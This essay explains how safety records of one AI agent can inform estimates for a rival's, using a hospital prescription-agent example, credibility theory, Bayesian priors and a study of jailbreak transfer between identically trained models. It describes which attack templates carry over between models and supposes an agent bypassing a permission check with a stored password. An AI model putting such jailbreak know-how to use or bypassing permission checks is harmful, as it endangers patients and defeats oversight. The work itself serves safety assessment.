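# When safety evidence about one developer's AI system should count for another's

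## The question, and the groups a new AI system can be compared with

Safety evidence about an AI system is anything that helps predict how often and how badly it will do harm, such as test results, records of monitored use, incident reports and design inspections. A new system has little of this evidence, so buyers, insurers and regulators judge it partly by evidence about other systems, such as the same company's earlier products, products built in the same way, or the industry's products as a whole. Makers and regulators of drugs, aircraft and medical devices have relied on evidence about other products for decades, under rules that specify when one product's record may stand in for another's, but the rules for AI are much newer.

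In an invented example, developer A sells an AI agent, a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The agent books hospital appointments, writes referral letters and renews routine prescriptions. In one year it completed 100,000 tasks under monitoring, and the monitors found no serious failure, meaning an action that harmed a patient or would have done so if nobody had stepped in. Developer B now launches a similar agent, which has completed 300 test tasks, also without a serious failure. A hospital must decide whether B's agent may renew prescriptions without a nurse checking each one. An insurer must set a premium, and a regulator must decide whether B has to repeat the trials that A went through. All three want to know how much they can infer about B's agent (the new system) from the record of A's agent (the tested system).

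They have a good reason to want to borrow A's evidence. If a system fails at a true rate *p* and tasks are independent, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So A's year without a failure would be unlikely if its failure rate were above 3 in 100,000, while B's 300 tests are compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 100. To match A's figure from its own record, B's agent would need 100,000 clean tasks, and it can hardly complete that many before someone deploys it.

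### What two systems can have in common

The behaviour of a language model depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers first choose an architecture, which specifies what kinds of layers the network has, how many, and how they connect, but not the values of the weights. A pretraining run is one complete training on a large body of data, which takes the weights from random starting values to the final weights of a base model. The base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers give it post-training, which shapes how it answers, including what it refuses to do. A hospital that buys an AI system gets the resulting model together with the instructions, filters, tools and permissions that developers put around it.

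Here, the developer is the organisation that post-trains the system and puts it on the market. It may not have pretrained the model itself, because some companies build on weights that others have published.

Two systems have the same architecture if they are built to the same design, even if two firms trained them on different data and ended up with unrelated weights. They share a pretraining run if both started from the final weights of that run, however each firm changed those weights afterwards. They have the same developer if one organisation post-trained and released both, even if it used different base models. They are in the same industry, which is the weakest tie, if both are sold for the same kind of work. Researchers have to measure how alike any of these ties makes two systems behave.

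### The reference class problem

A reference class is a group of cases whose record you use to estimate a probability for a new case. B's new agent belongs to several. Suppose A's agent and B's new agent both come from one pretraining run, whose weights a third company published. Suppose also that B built its two earlier agents on a different base model with a different architecture. The invented records might look like this.

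| Reference class for B's agent | Systems | Monitored tasks | Serious failures | Rate | Failures to expect in 50,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same industry | 40 | 2,000,000 | 400 | 1 in 5,000 | 10 |
| Same architecture | 12 | 600,000 | 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| Same pretraining run | 3 | 120,000 | 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5 |
| Same developer | 2 | 50,000 | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |

A hospital that plans to give the agent 50,000 tasks a year should expect two or three serious failures, or fifty, depending on which row it reads. The counts in both rows are correct, but the estimate depends on the comparison group, just as the chance that a particular aircraft will crash depends on whether it is estimated from all aircraft, that make, or that airline's fleet.

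The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This helps when one class contains another. Every system from the shared pretraining run also has the shared architecture, and every system with that architecture is in the industry, so the advice is to use 1 in 20,000 rather than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 5,000, provided that three systems are enough for reliable statistics. But it gives no way to choose between the shared run and the shared developer. Neither class contains the other, B's agent belongs to both, and their rates differ by a factor of twenty. The class of agents that developer B made from this pretraining run would settle the choice, but its only member is B's agent, which has had 300 tests.

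The reference class problem arises for the frequentist theory of probability, which equates a probability with a frequency in some group. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival theories face versions of it, including the subjectivist theory, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues that a doctor who treats a patient's risk as a degree of belief must still decide which objective considerations to base that belief on. An insurer therefore can't avoid the problem by calling 1 in 10,000 its own degree of belief about B's agent, because its actuaries still had to base that number on something.

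Narrowing the class leaves fewer systems to compare, as the row for the shared pretraining run shows. A's agent contributed 100,000 of the 120,000 tasks and none of the failures. The other two agents had six failures in 20,000 tasks, about 1 in 3,300. The pooled rate of 1 in 20,000 describes none of the three. If it had applied to A's agent, the chance of a year without failures would have been below 1%. The hospital wants to know how a fourth system will behave, and the 120,000 tasks come from only three systems. Widening the class to the whole industry gives it forty, but many of those have different weights, tools and monitors. Statisticians often compromise by partial pooling, a weighted mix of a system's own record and its class's record, but somebody still has to choose the class.

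### Consistency with many classes at once

Picking one class may be unnecessary. A 2025 proposal instead uses a forecasting method whose results agree with the records of many classes at once. This property, called multicalibration, comes from computer science research on fairness in automated prediction. Let a method *f* assign to each case *e* a probability of failure *f*(*e*). The method is consistent with a class *S*, up to an error ε, if its average forecast over *S* is within ε of the share of cases in *S* that failed. It is multicalibrated for a list of classes if it is consistent with every class on the list, including classes that overlap. For hospital agents, the same method's forecasts would have to be right on average for developer B's products, for the products of the shared pretraining run and for the industry.

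Two methods can both pass and still disagree about individual cases. If they disagree often, the cases where they disagree can be used to test them again. If the methods differ by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of all cases, those cases fall into two groups, one where the first method's forecast is higher and one where the second's is. The larger group holds at least ε/2 of all cases. Within it, the two average forecasts are more than ε apart, so the observed failure rate cannot be within ε/2 of both, and at least one method is wrong there. Correcting that method lowers its squared error. Since squared error cannot go below zero, the corrections eventually stop, and the two methods then give nearly the same forecasts in nearly all cases.

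The amount of data required grows as the tolerance shrinks and as the rarest class on the list gets rarer, but it grows only slowly with the number of classes. For methods that start with a squared error of at most 0.1, reaching agreement to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, takes about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 cases. A hospital chain that forecasts which patients will return within twelve weeks has that many cases, but someone who forecasts the safety of AI agents has forty if each system counts as one case.

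Counting tasks as cases instead gives plenty of cases, but the mathematics applies only if the sample comes from the same population as the cases to be forecast, and the sample contains almost nothing from B's agent. The tolerance, ε, is also far too loose. Two methods that gave failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000 would count as agreeing, because those rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.0005 multiplies the number of cases needed by ten million if everything else stays the same. Rare failures lower the starting error, which reduces that number, but not nearly enough.

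Even with enough data, the benefit would go mainly to people who make many forecasts. An insurer with policies on all forty agents can tolerate a wrong figure for B's agent if its figures are accurate overall. The hospital is buying only one agent, and the method doesn't settle which class to use for a single case. But the hospital can ask anyone who offers it one number whether the same method, run on older agents, would have matched both the record of B's earlier products and the record of the shared run. A forecaster who had read 1 in 20,000 off the table would fail that check badly.

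### The extrapolator's circle

The table also doesn't show why A's agent had a clean year. If the hospital knew the cause, and knew that B's agent shares it, it would no longer need to argue about which row to use. *Across the Boundaries* (2008), by the philosopher Daniel Steel, examines this kind of inference among biologists who apply results from rats to people and economists who apply results from a pilot programme to a new population.

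The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that under this policy, oddly, it is easiest to apply one case's results to another when people know least, because people who know nothing about either case have no reason to object. A careful hospital would therefore want positive grounds for thinking that the two agents are alike in whatever produces safe behaviour, and to get them it has to study B's agent. But if it studies B's agent closely enough to be sure, it has learned how that agent behaves and no longer needs the evidence from A's year. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

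Steel's solution is to compare only the stages where a difference would matter. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* (Athéa and Heck, 2026) breaks this method, called comparative process tracing, into three steps. Researchers work out the causal chain in the tested case by experiment, identify the points where the new case is likely to diverge, and judge whether the differences at those points are large enough to block the inference. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Rats turned out to be the better guide to humans. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three species, but in the second phase mice neutralise the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not.

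Sometimes it is enough to compare two systems at a single stage. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains the role of what Steel calls a bottleneck, a late stage through which every influence on the outcome has to pass. Any earlier difference that affects the outcome will show up there. A hospital's permission check may be such a stage. A wrong renewal happens when the model misreads a request, the agent sends an order, and the check lets it through. If every order goes through the check, the hospital can test it with bad orders and see which ones it stops, without comparing how the two models interpret requests. A's clean year is then partly evidence about the check, and that part carries over for as long as the hospital keeps the check in place. It carries over less well if A's agent sent too few bad orders to test the check much.

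Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, think that Steel has not escaped the problem. They argue that someone had to study human metabolism to show that it resembles the rat's, and that the human study makes the rat experiments redundant. This seems too strong. A laboratory study of how human cells handle aflatoxin does not by itself establish that people who eat it get cancer, and the rat experiments supply the missing evidence.

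Their other objection, that nobody can be sure nothing bypasses the bottleneck, is harder to answer. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs had triggered a mechanism that nobody suspected. Similarly, an agent could bypass the permission check by finding a stored password and writing directly to the pharmacy's database. A's year would provide no evidence of this risk if A's agent never had access to that database.

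Khosrowi raises a different difficulty, about timing. When researchers asked whether aflatoxin causes cancer in humans, many people had already eaten it and fallen ill, so there were human data to compare with the animal results. There are no such data for a policy that nobody has yet tried in a place. If no one has ever handed out mosquito nets in a region, a survey there cannot show whether people would hang them over beds or fish with them. B's agent is in the same position on the day it launches. Khosrowi does think some parts can be tested separately. Researchers can try the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net. Similarly, the hospital can run B's agent on copies of old requests with the prescription software disconnected. Steel's method also supports only the claim that a cause operates in the new case, and the strength of its effect can still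 differ. An insurer who knows that ambiguous requests can cause errors in both agents still doesn't know how often B's agent will make them.

Where nobody knows the mechanism well enough to compare stages, Athéa and Heck describe a fallback, which is to look at how well borrowed evidence has predicted results before. If earlier results in mice correctly predicted what related drugs did in people, that is some reason to trust the next prediction. For AI agents, this would mean checking how often a year without safety problems for one developer's product was followed by another for a rival's similar product.

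Howick and colleagues suggest a more direct approach for treatments that have done well in a trial, which is to introduce them slowly and adjust according to systematic observation. The hospital could let B's agent book appointments at once and keep the nurse involved in prescriptions while a record builds up. After 3,000 renewals without a serious failure, it would be hard to believe that the agent's failure rate was as high as the 1 in 1,000 of B's earlier agents. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 20,000 in the same way would take 60,000 renewals.

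## How to calculate the weight of another system's record

### What a clean record supports by itself

The figure of 60,000 renewals comes from the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* independent tests without a failure. This approximates the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The exact value is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the form that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses for small medical trials. The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The two bounds are almost the same for 300 tests, but for ten tests the exact bound is 26% and the rule gives 30%.

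Drug companies use the rule of three for side effects that no patient in a trial had, and they also apply it to subgroups. Likewise, if only 30 of B's 300 tests involved prescriptions for children, the bound for children is 1 in 10. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule can make a very rare side effect look common just because the trials were small. This happens because, when a side effect turns up only after a drug is on sale, regulators want companies to calculate its frequency by applying the rule to the trials rather than from the reports that come in.

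The same thing happens when the bound is treated as a forecast. A hospital that multiplied 1 in 100 by 50,000 tasks a year would plan for 500 serious failures annually from an agent that has never had one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious figures can backfire in later calculations, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". A forecast needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test results come in. Priors meant to be neutral give different forecasts here. After 300 clean tests, a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1 in 302, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1 in 602. The obvious improvement is to base the prior on other systems' records.

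B's 300 tests are also worth much less if they aren't independent, for example if they were thirty rewordings of each of ten requests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analysed the case where an assessor suspects that successes come in clusters. In some of their scenarios, a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with some failures, because an unbroken string of successes is also what you would see if all the tests were effectively the same test.

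### The credibility formula

Full pooling treats every system in the class as the same system, so B's agent gets the class's rate. No pooling uses only the system's own record, so B's agent gets a rate of zero from its 300 clean tests. Partial pooling combines the two rates, which requires calculating the weight *Z* to put on the system's own record.

Insurers faced this question long ago, because a driver with two years of history is in much the same position as B's agent. American insurers used a weighted average and called the weight credibility. The method worked in practice before anyone had a general proof of it. Buhlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, derived it without assuming a particular distribution of losses or risks.

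The derivation is short. Call the new system's true failure rate θ, the rate observed in its *n* tests *x*, and the class average μ. The estimate is *Zx* + (1 − *Z*)μ, and its error is

*Z*(*x* − θ) + (1 − *Z*)(μ − θ).

The first term is the luck of the tests. Its average square is *Z*²*v*/*n*, where *v* is the average within-system variance, meaning how much a single test result varies around the system's own rate. The second term measures how unusual the system is for its class. Its average square is (1 − *Z*)²τ², where τ² is the between-system variance. Test luck averages out to zero for any given system, so the two terms are uncorrelated and the expected squared error is simply *Z*²*v*/*n* + (1 − *Z*)²τ². This is smallest when *Zv*/*n* = (1 − *Z*)τ², which rearranges to

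*Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*), with *k* = *v*/τ².

For pass/fail tests, *v* is μ(1 − μ) − τ². If a class has an average failure rate of 5% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across systems, then τ² is 0.0025, *v* is 0.045 and *k* is 18. If the standard deviation is instead 1 point, τ² is 0.0001, *v* is 0.0474 and *k* is 474.

| Standard deviation of true rates | *k* | Estimate after 18 clean tests | Estimate after 300 clean tests |
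|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 18 | 2.5% | 0.28% |
| 1 point | 474 | 4.8% | 3.1% |

A class's record counts for more when its members are more alike. In the varied class, 18 tests of the new system carry as much weight as everything known about the class. In the uniform class, the estimate is still above 3% after 300 clean tests, because most of the good result counts as luck under the formula.

*k* acts like a number of imaginary earlier tests. openacttexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, an open actuarial textbook, covers the case where the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In that case, the credibility estimate exactly matches the full Bayesian answer, and *k* is the sum of the beta distribution's two parameters. The class's record can therefore count for at most *k* tests. If the standard deviation were 5 points, a class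 with a thousand systems and a billion monitored tasks would give μ almost perfectly but still count as only 18 tests in judging B's agent.

Serious failures are much rarer than 5%, which raises *k*. When the standard deviation of the true rates equals their average, *k* is roughly one divided by the average, so a class that averages 1 in 10,000 has a *k* of about 10,000. B's 300 tests would then get a weight of 3%. When failures are this rare, a new system's estimate depends mostly on its class's average until the system has many more tests of its own, even if the class was poorly chosen.

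### Classes inside classes

Classes are often nested, as when a model belongs to a developer and the developer belongs to an industry. Jewell (1975), in *The Use of Collateral Data in Credibility Theory*, built a version of the formula in which other contracts in an insurer's portfolio provide evidence about the group a contract came from. Taylor (1979), in *Credibility analysis of a general hierarchical model*, extended Jewell's version to more levels and showed that it reduces to a series of ordinary credibility calculations.

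Suppose the industry's average failure rate is 5%, developers' averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and each developer's systems vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variances, 16 and 9, add up to 25, so the standard deviation across all systems is 5 points. Developer B's two earlier systems each failed 10 of their 500 tests, a rate of 2%.

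The first step is to estimate B's own average. An estimate from only two systems has an error variance of about 5 squared points, so the weight on B's record is 16/(16 + 5), or about 76%, and B's estimated average is 2.7%. This replaces the industry's 5% as the expected failure rate of B's new system before any tests. It is also a more certain estimate, so the new system now needs about 35 tests of its own, rather than 18, to weigh as much as what is already known.

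Nearly all of that error variance of 5 comes from B having only two earlier systems. The limited number of tests contributes about half a squared point, so testing those two systems ten times as much would barely reduce the variance, but adding a third system would reduce it substantially.

Car insurers deal with the same structure. Sundt, in *Two Credibility Regression Approaches for the Classification of Passenger Cars*, predicted claims for Norwegian cars from technical features such as price and weight, and added a level for the make. Ohlsson did something similar for car models with data from a Swedish insurer. An insurer of AI agents could likewise make a first estimate from features it can see, such as whether an agent can send orders without approval, and then correct it with the developer's record. The pretraining run and the developer overlap, but neither sits inside the other,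 so the statistician has to give them separate terms, each with its own variance, and estimate both at once.

### When old and new results conflict

Statisticians who run clinical trials sometimes add patients from earlier trials to the comparison group, so that fewer new patients have to take a placebo. The earlier patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded, so statisticians give the earlier data less weight.

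A power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, called the discount factor. For simple counts, this is the same as multiplying the old sample size by that factor. With a discount factor of 0.1, A's 100,000 clean tasks count as 10,000. But the factor stays the same regardless of how B's agent performs. If B's agent then fails 3 of its 300 tests, the estimated failure rate is still only about 1 in 2,600, because the 10,000 borrowed successes outweigh the three failures.

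A robust mixture prior allows for the chance that the old data are irrelevant. Suppose the hospital gives 80% weight to a prior built from A's discounted record and 20% to a wide prior with an average of about 1 in 100. As results arrive, Bayes' rule moves weight towards whichever prior predicted them better.

| Failures in B's 300 tests | Estimate with the power prior | Estimate with the mixture prior | Weight left on A's record in the mixture |
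|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,300 | 1 in 4,100 | 94% |
| 1 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 310 | 38% |
| 3 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |

The chance of exactly one failure in 300 tests of B was about 3% under the prior built from A's record and 19% under the wide prior. A single failure therefore removes most of the weight given to A's record, and after three failures the estimate is the same as B's tests alone would have given.

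This looks like the right behaviour, but it depends on the choice of wide prior, which is easy to get wrong. If the wide prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it puts nearly all its probability on absurdly high failure rates and gives one failure in 300 a chance of only 0.3%. A's record then keeps 97% of the weight after the first failure, so the hospital is slower to notice that B's agent is different, even though this prior seems to assume less.

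### "Probably no worse than the old one"

Few assessors can honestly write down a complete prior. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) suggests that engineers with data on an old system should ask experts how much the new design is likely to change reliability. Assessors have to decide before they have enough experience with the new system to correct a bad prior.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a method for cases such as a nuclear plant that replaces its emergency shutdown software. In this method, which uses conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as being 90% sure that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Many priors fit that statement, so the method finds the one that gives the worst forecast after the test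 results are in, and the assessor claims no more than that forecast. In this example, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% at a single higher rate. After *n* tests without a failure, that higher rate is slightly above 1/*n*, because the tests would have made a much higher rate implausible and a much lower one would barely worsen the forecast.

When a new system replaces an old one, the assessor states two beliefs. For example, they might be 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong could be as high as 1% + 10% = 11%, so the assessor can only be 89% sure that both are right. In the worst case, the new system has an 89% chance of having a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and an 11% chance of failing on every demand. Its expected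 failure rate is then 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11, or about 11%.

That is useless for a reactor, but a few tests improve it quickly. After 10 clean tests the worst case is 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is 0.104%. It never gets below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because "no worse" allows the new system to be exactly as bad as the old one, and the old one may be exactly at its bound. To claim more, the assessor needs a stronger belief about the old system. If there is an even chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to 0.0037%. That assumption can be reasonable for a small program with a precise specification, but it seems very hard to defend for an agent that reads free text from patients.

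Littlewood and colleagues also found that an assessor who is certain the new system is at least as good as the old one will be too optimistic if they use the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. After the new system passes 100,000 tests without a failure, this prior gives it an expected failure rate of about 1 in 112,000, but the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is about 1 in 38,000. The old system might have been terrible, and a new system that improved on it might still be mediocre. A mediocre system can pass many tests that a terrible one would fail, so passing them rules out less than this prior assumes.

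Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst-case prior depends on the claim being assessed. A prior that is conservative for one claim may therefore not be conservative for another. A hospital that wants the expected failure rate and an insurer that wants the chance of a year without failures need separate calculations.

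A's record can be quite valuable under this method. Suppose the hospital is 95% sure that A's agent fails less than 3 times in 100,000 tasks, and 80% sure that B's agent is no worse. After B's 300 clean tests, the worst-case expected failure rate is about 1 in 2,500. With a flat prior and the tests alone, it would be 1 in 302. Another 1,300 clean tests, for a total of 1,600, would lower the rate to 1 in 10,000. Reaching that rate without A's record would take about 10,000 clean tests.

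The hospital would need a reason to assume 80%. Suppose it knows only that both agents belong to a class whose true failure rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks. Before either agent has a record, the chance that B's is no worse than A's is one half. After A's agent completes 100,000 tasks without a failure, that chance drops to 1 in 12, because the clean record is evidence that A's agent is one of the best in its class, and another agent picked from the class is unlikely to match it. So the better A's record is, the less anyone can assume that B's agent is as good, and B has to give specific reasons to think it is.

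*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) lists several grounds for believing that a new system is at least as safe as an old one. The strongest is that the new system consists of the old one plus an independent safety monitor. Every request that defeats the new system would also have defeated the old one, so the new failure rate can't be higher unless the monitor itself causes failures. Fixing known defects is a weaker ground, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. A better development process is weaker still, because a good process sometimes produces a bad product. B could use the strongest argument if it had taken A's whole agent and added a check, but not if it only started from the same base model.

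The same mathematics applies when one system is used in two environments, where the claim is that the new environment is no harder than the old one. European engineers wrongly believed this when they reused the inertial platform of the Ariane IV rocket on Ariane V. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic and software systems, avoids the problem by accepting past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this throws away useful evidence, because small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. Their objection is fair for small changes, but it is still difficult to put a number on confidence in such a claim, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real assessment in which anyone had done so.

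### Too few systems to compare

The credibility formula requires the variance between systems, and in 1965 Buhlmann remarked that nobody had yet tackled estimating it from data. The usual method now is to take the variance of the observed rates and subtract the part that chance alone would produce. With few systems, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. In an exercise from openacttexts, one policyholder has 3, 0 and 0 claims in three years and another has 3, 0 and 3. The variance of their averages is 0.5 and the part attributed to chance is 1, so the estimated variance between policyholders is −0.5.

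The three agents from the shared pretraining run are hardly better. If each of the other two agents had three failures in 10,000 tasks, the textbook's formula for records of unequal length would give a standard deviation between systems of 2 in 10,000 and a *k* of 1,250. If A's agent had also failed, with twenty failures instead of none, the same formula would give a negative variance.

Running more tests per system doesn't remove this uncertainty. Even if someone knew the true failure rates of five developers' systems exactly, and those rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the standard deviation across the whole class would run from 3 to 14 points. In the class with an average of 5%, *k* could then be anywhere from less than 2 to about 50. This interval assumes that failure rates are normally distributed, but real ones cluster near zero with a few bad exceptions,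 which makes the spread even harder to estimate.

*On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2025) studies a standard method that pulls each group's estimate towards the average of all groups. The strength of the pull is proportional to the number of groups minus three, so the method needs at least four groups. With twelve nearly identical groups, it reduces the total squared error to about a quarter of what separate estimates would give. But when the groups' true values are almost unrelated, pulling the estimates towards a value fixed in advance works better than using the groups' average.

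A biosecurity trial provides an example of partial pooling in AI safety research. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that model the steps for making a virus. Half could use language models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the group without. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

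The researchers then fitted a model that partially pooled the results across tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical untested task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling let them make this estimate and probably rule out a large effect, but five tasks were too few to show whether there was any benefit. The analysis also doesn't show how well evidence about one developer's system applies to another's, because participants could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the researchers pooled results across tasks, not models.

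An assessor can't calculate *k* for a catastrophe that has never happened. If every system has a count of zero, the estimated variance is zero both within and between systems, and *k* is zero divided by zero. The data therefore don't show how alike the systems are in this respect. If an assessor pools them anyway, the rule of three still applies. Two million tasks without a catastrophe across the whole industry put the upper bound at 1 in 670,000 per task. At that rate, an industry that completes a billion tasks a year could have 1,500 catastrophes a year. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way. An assessor can still count and pool the events that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an agent's attempts to get around a permission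 check.

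## What AI systems from the same developer, training run or industry have in common

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI systems in the same class differ on jailbreaks, cheating by agents and dangerous answers to medical questions. None of these measurements gives a between-system variance for wrongly renewed prescriptions, but they help identify which ties between two systems make them fail in similar ways.

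### The same pretraining run

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, often by wrapping the request in a story or false instructions. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same jailbreaks work on two models that had the same pretraining data and safety training but came from separate pretraining runs.

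Chang and colleagues began with 25 data recipes, which are different ways of choosing, filtering and mixing text for pretraining. Other researchers had already published three pretraining runs for each recipe, which differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The resulting 75 base models all had the same architecture and a billion weights, which is small by current standards. Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the training examples, which made 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. An automated judge marked the refusals, and a model's break rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 answers that were not refusals.

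For every pair of models, the researchers correlated the two models' break rates across prompts. They corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt, so two models with the same true break rate on every prompt would have a correlation of 1.

| What the two models share | Correlation of break rates | Prompts that reliably break one model and also reliably break the other | How often a lead of 10 to 20 points between two attacks reverses |
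|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

"Reliably" here means at least nine times in ten. Most of the drop in every column comes from changing the run, and changing the data as well adds little. The researchers also repeated one pretraining run twice on their own machines, with the same data, data order and starting weights. The models from these reruns correlated with the original run's models, and with each other, at only 0.844 on average. Tiny differences in how graphics chips carry out arithmetic are apparently enough to change the outcome of training. So a developer can't recreate a tested model's strengths or weaknesses by repeating the same training procedure.

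Attack results from one model are more useful for finding another's weaknesses if the two share a training run. Some of the prompts combined a harmful request with one of 91 attack templates. The template that worked best against one model also worked best against its twin from the same run in 67% of pairs, compared with 27% when the second model came from another run on the same data. In the hospital example, A's agent and B's agent share a pretraining run, so B should start its own tests with the messages that made A's agent misbehave.

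The differences between runs are easy to overstate, though. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model and tried them on others. The prompts worked 93% as often on a model from another run of the same data, and 92% as often on a model with different data. Nearly all models refuse the plainest requests and give way to the strongest templates, so even unrelated pairs correlate at 0.779. When the researchers removed the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request, the advantage of sharing a run grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The strongest attacks carry over widely, while a shared run matters most for unusual combinations of template and request that work on one model for no obvious reason.

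An insurer cares more about how often a model breaks than about which prompts break it, and the training data affect the break rate much more than they affect which prompts work. Differences between data recipes accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' overall break rates, differences between base models from the same recipe for 32%, and the order of post-training examples given to copies of one base model for 19%. The 95% intervals are wide, at 12% to 70%, 16% to 59% and 11% to 37% respectively.

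These shares can be used directly in the credibility formula, where the number of tests a class's record counts for is inversely proportional to the between-system variance. Copies of one run have only 19% of the variance across the whole set, so a precisely known average for a run should count for about five times as many tests as the average for all 150 models. Given the interval, the factor could be from about three to nine. Models that share a data recipe have 51% of the variance, so a precisely known average for a recipe should count for about twice as many tests as the average for all 150.

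However, one model's break rate is a poor estimate of its recipe's average. It typically missed that average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the recipes' averages differed from one another (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the wrong order in 23% of cases. A's clean year is the record of one product, so it is similarly weak evidence about everything else that came from the same data.

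### What small models of one architecture can't show

0.984 is probably close to the highest figure that the products of two rival firms would reach. The twins had the same post-training examples in a different order, while A and B would each write their own examples and want their agents to refuse different things. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with another public set, and the advantage of sharing a run stayed about the same (0.178 instead of 0.175). But the models they compared had all learned from the new set, so a hospital can't use that result to judge how alike two models are when one learned from the original set and the other from the new one.

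The models tested also covered too narrow a range of sizes to extrapolate to commercial models. The advantage was 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 for those with 300 million and 0.171 for those with a billion. Larger models might converge on the same understanding of what counts as harmful, or their extra capacity might let them differ more. The researchers left out reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model tries things and gets rewards for good results, which commercial developers use heavily, especially for agents. The small models also only answered single prompts and had no tools to misuse.

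All 150 models had the same architecture, so the study can't show how much architecture contributes to their similarity. Two models with different data correlated at 0.779, but they also had the same architecture and post-training, and either could have made them more alike. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work by Hughes and others in which jailbreaks ranked similarly in difficulty across quite different models, though less so for one model with extra defences. This suggests that much of the similarity doesn't depend on architecture. An insurer who groups B's agent with every other system of the same architecture is relying on the shared feature with the least evidence behind it.

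The automated judge also missed many refusals. It put the average break rate at 53%, which an audit lowered to 28%. These errors affect the break rate more than the comparison between models. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, agreement was still 0.156 higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs. The difference was 0.203 when the judge labelled the same answers.

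### Models built on another firm's weights or answers

A company that builds on published weights inherits everything in them, then changes some of it through further training. The twin study suggests that particular weak spots survive ordinary post-training. Chang and colleagues also cite work in which a model's cognitive biases depended more on its base model than on the examples later used to train it to follow instructions.

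Refusals seem to change more easily. One reviewed study found that further training on harmless examples changes how harmful a model is overall, by an amount that depends on the random seed. Another compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of the text, and found that they refused differently after identical post-training. If B continued the pretraining of a published model for a while on medical notes, then added its own post-training, its refusals might differ noticeably from A's, even though nearly all the computation behind the two models was the same.

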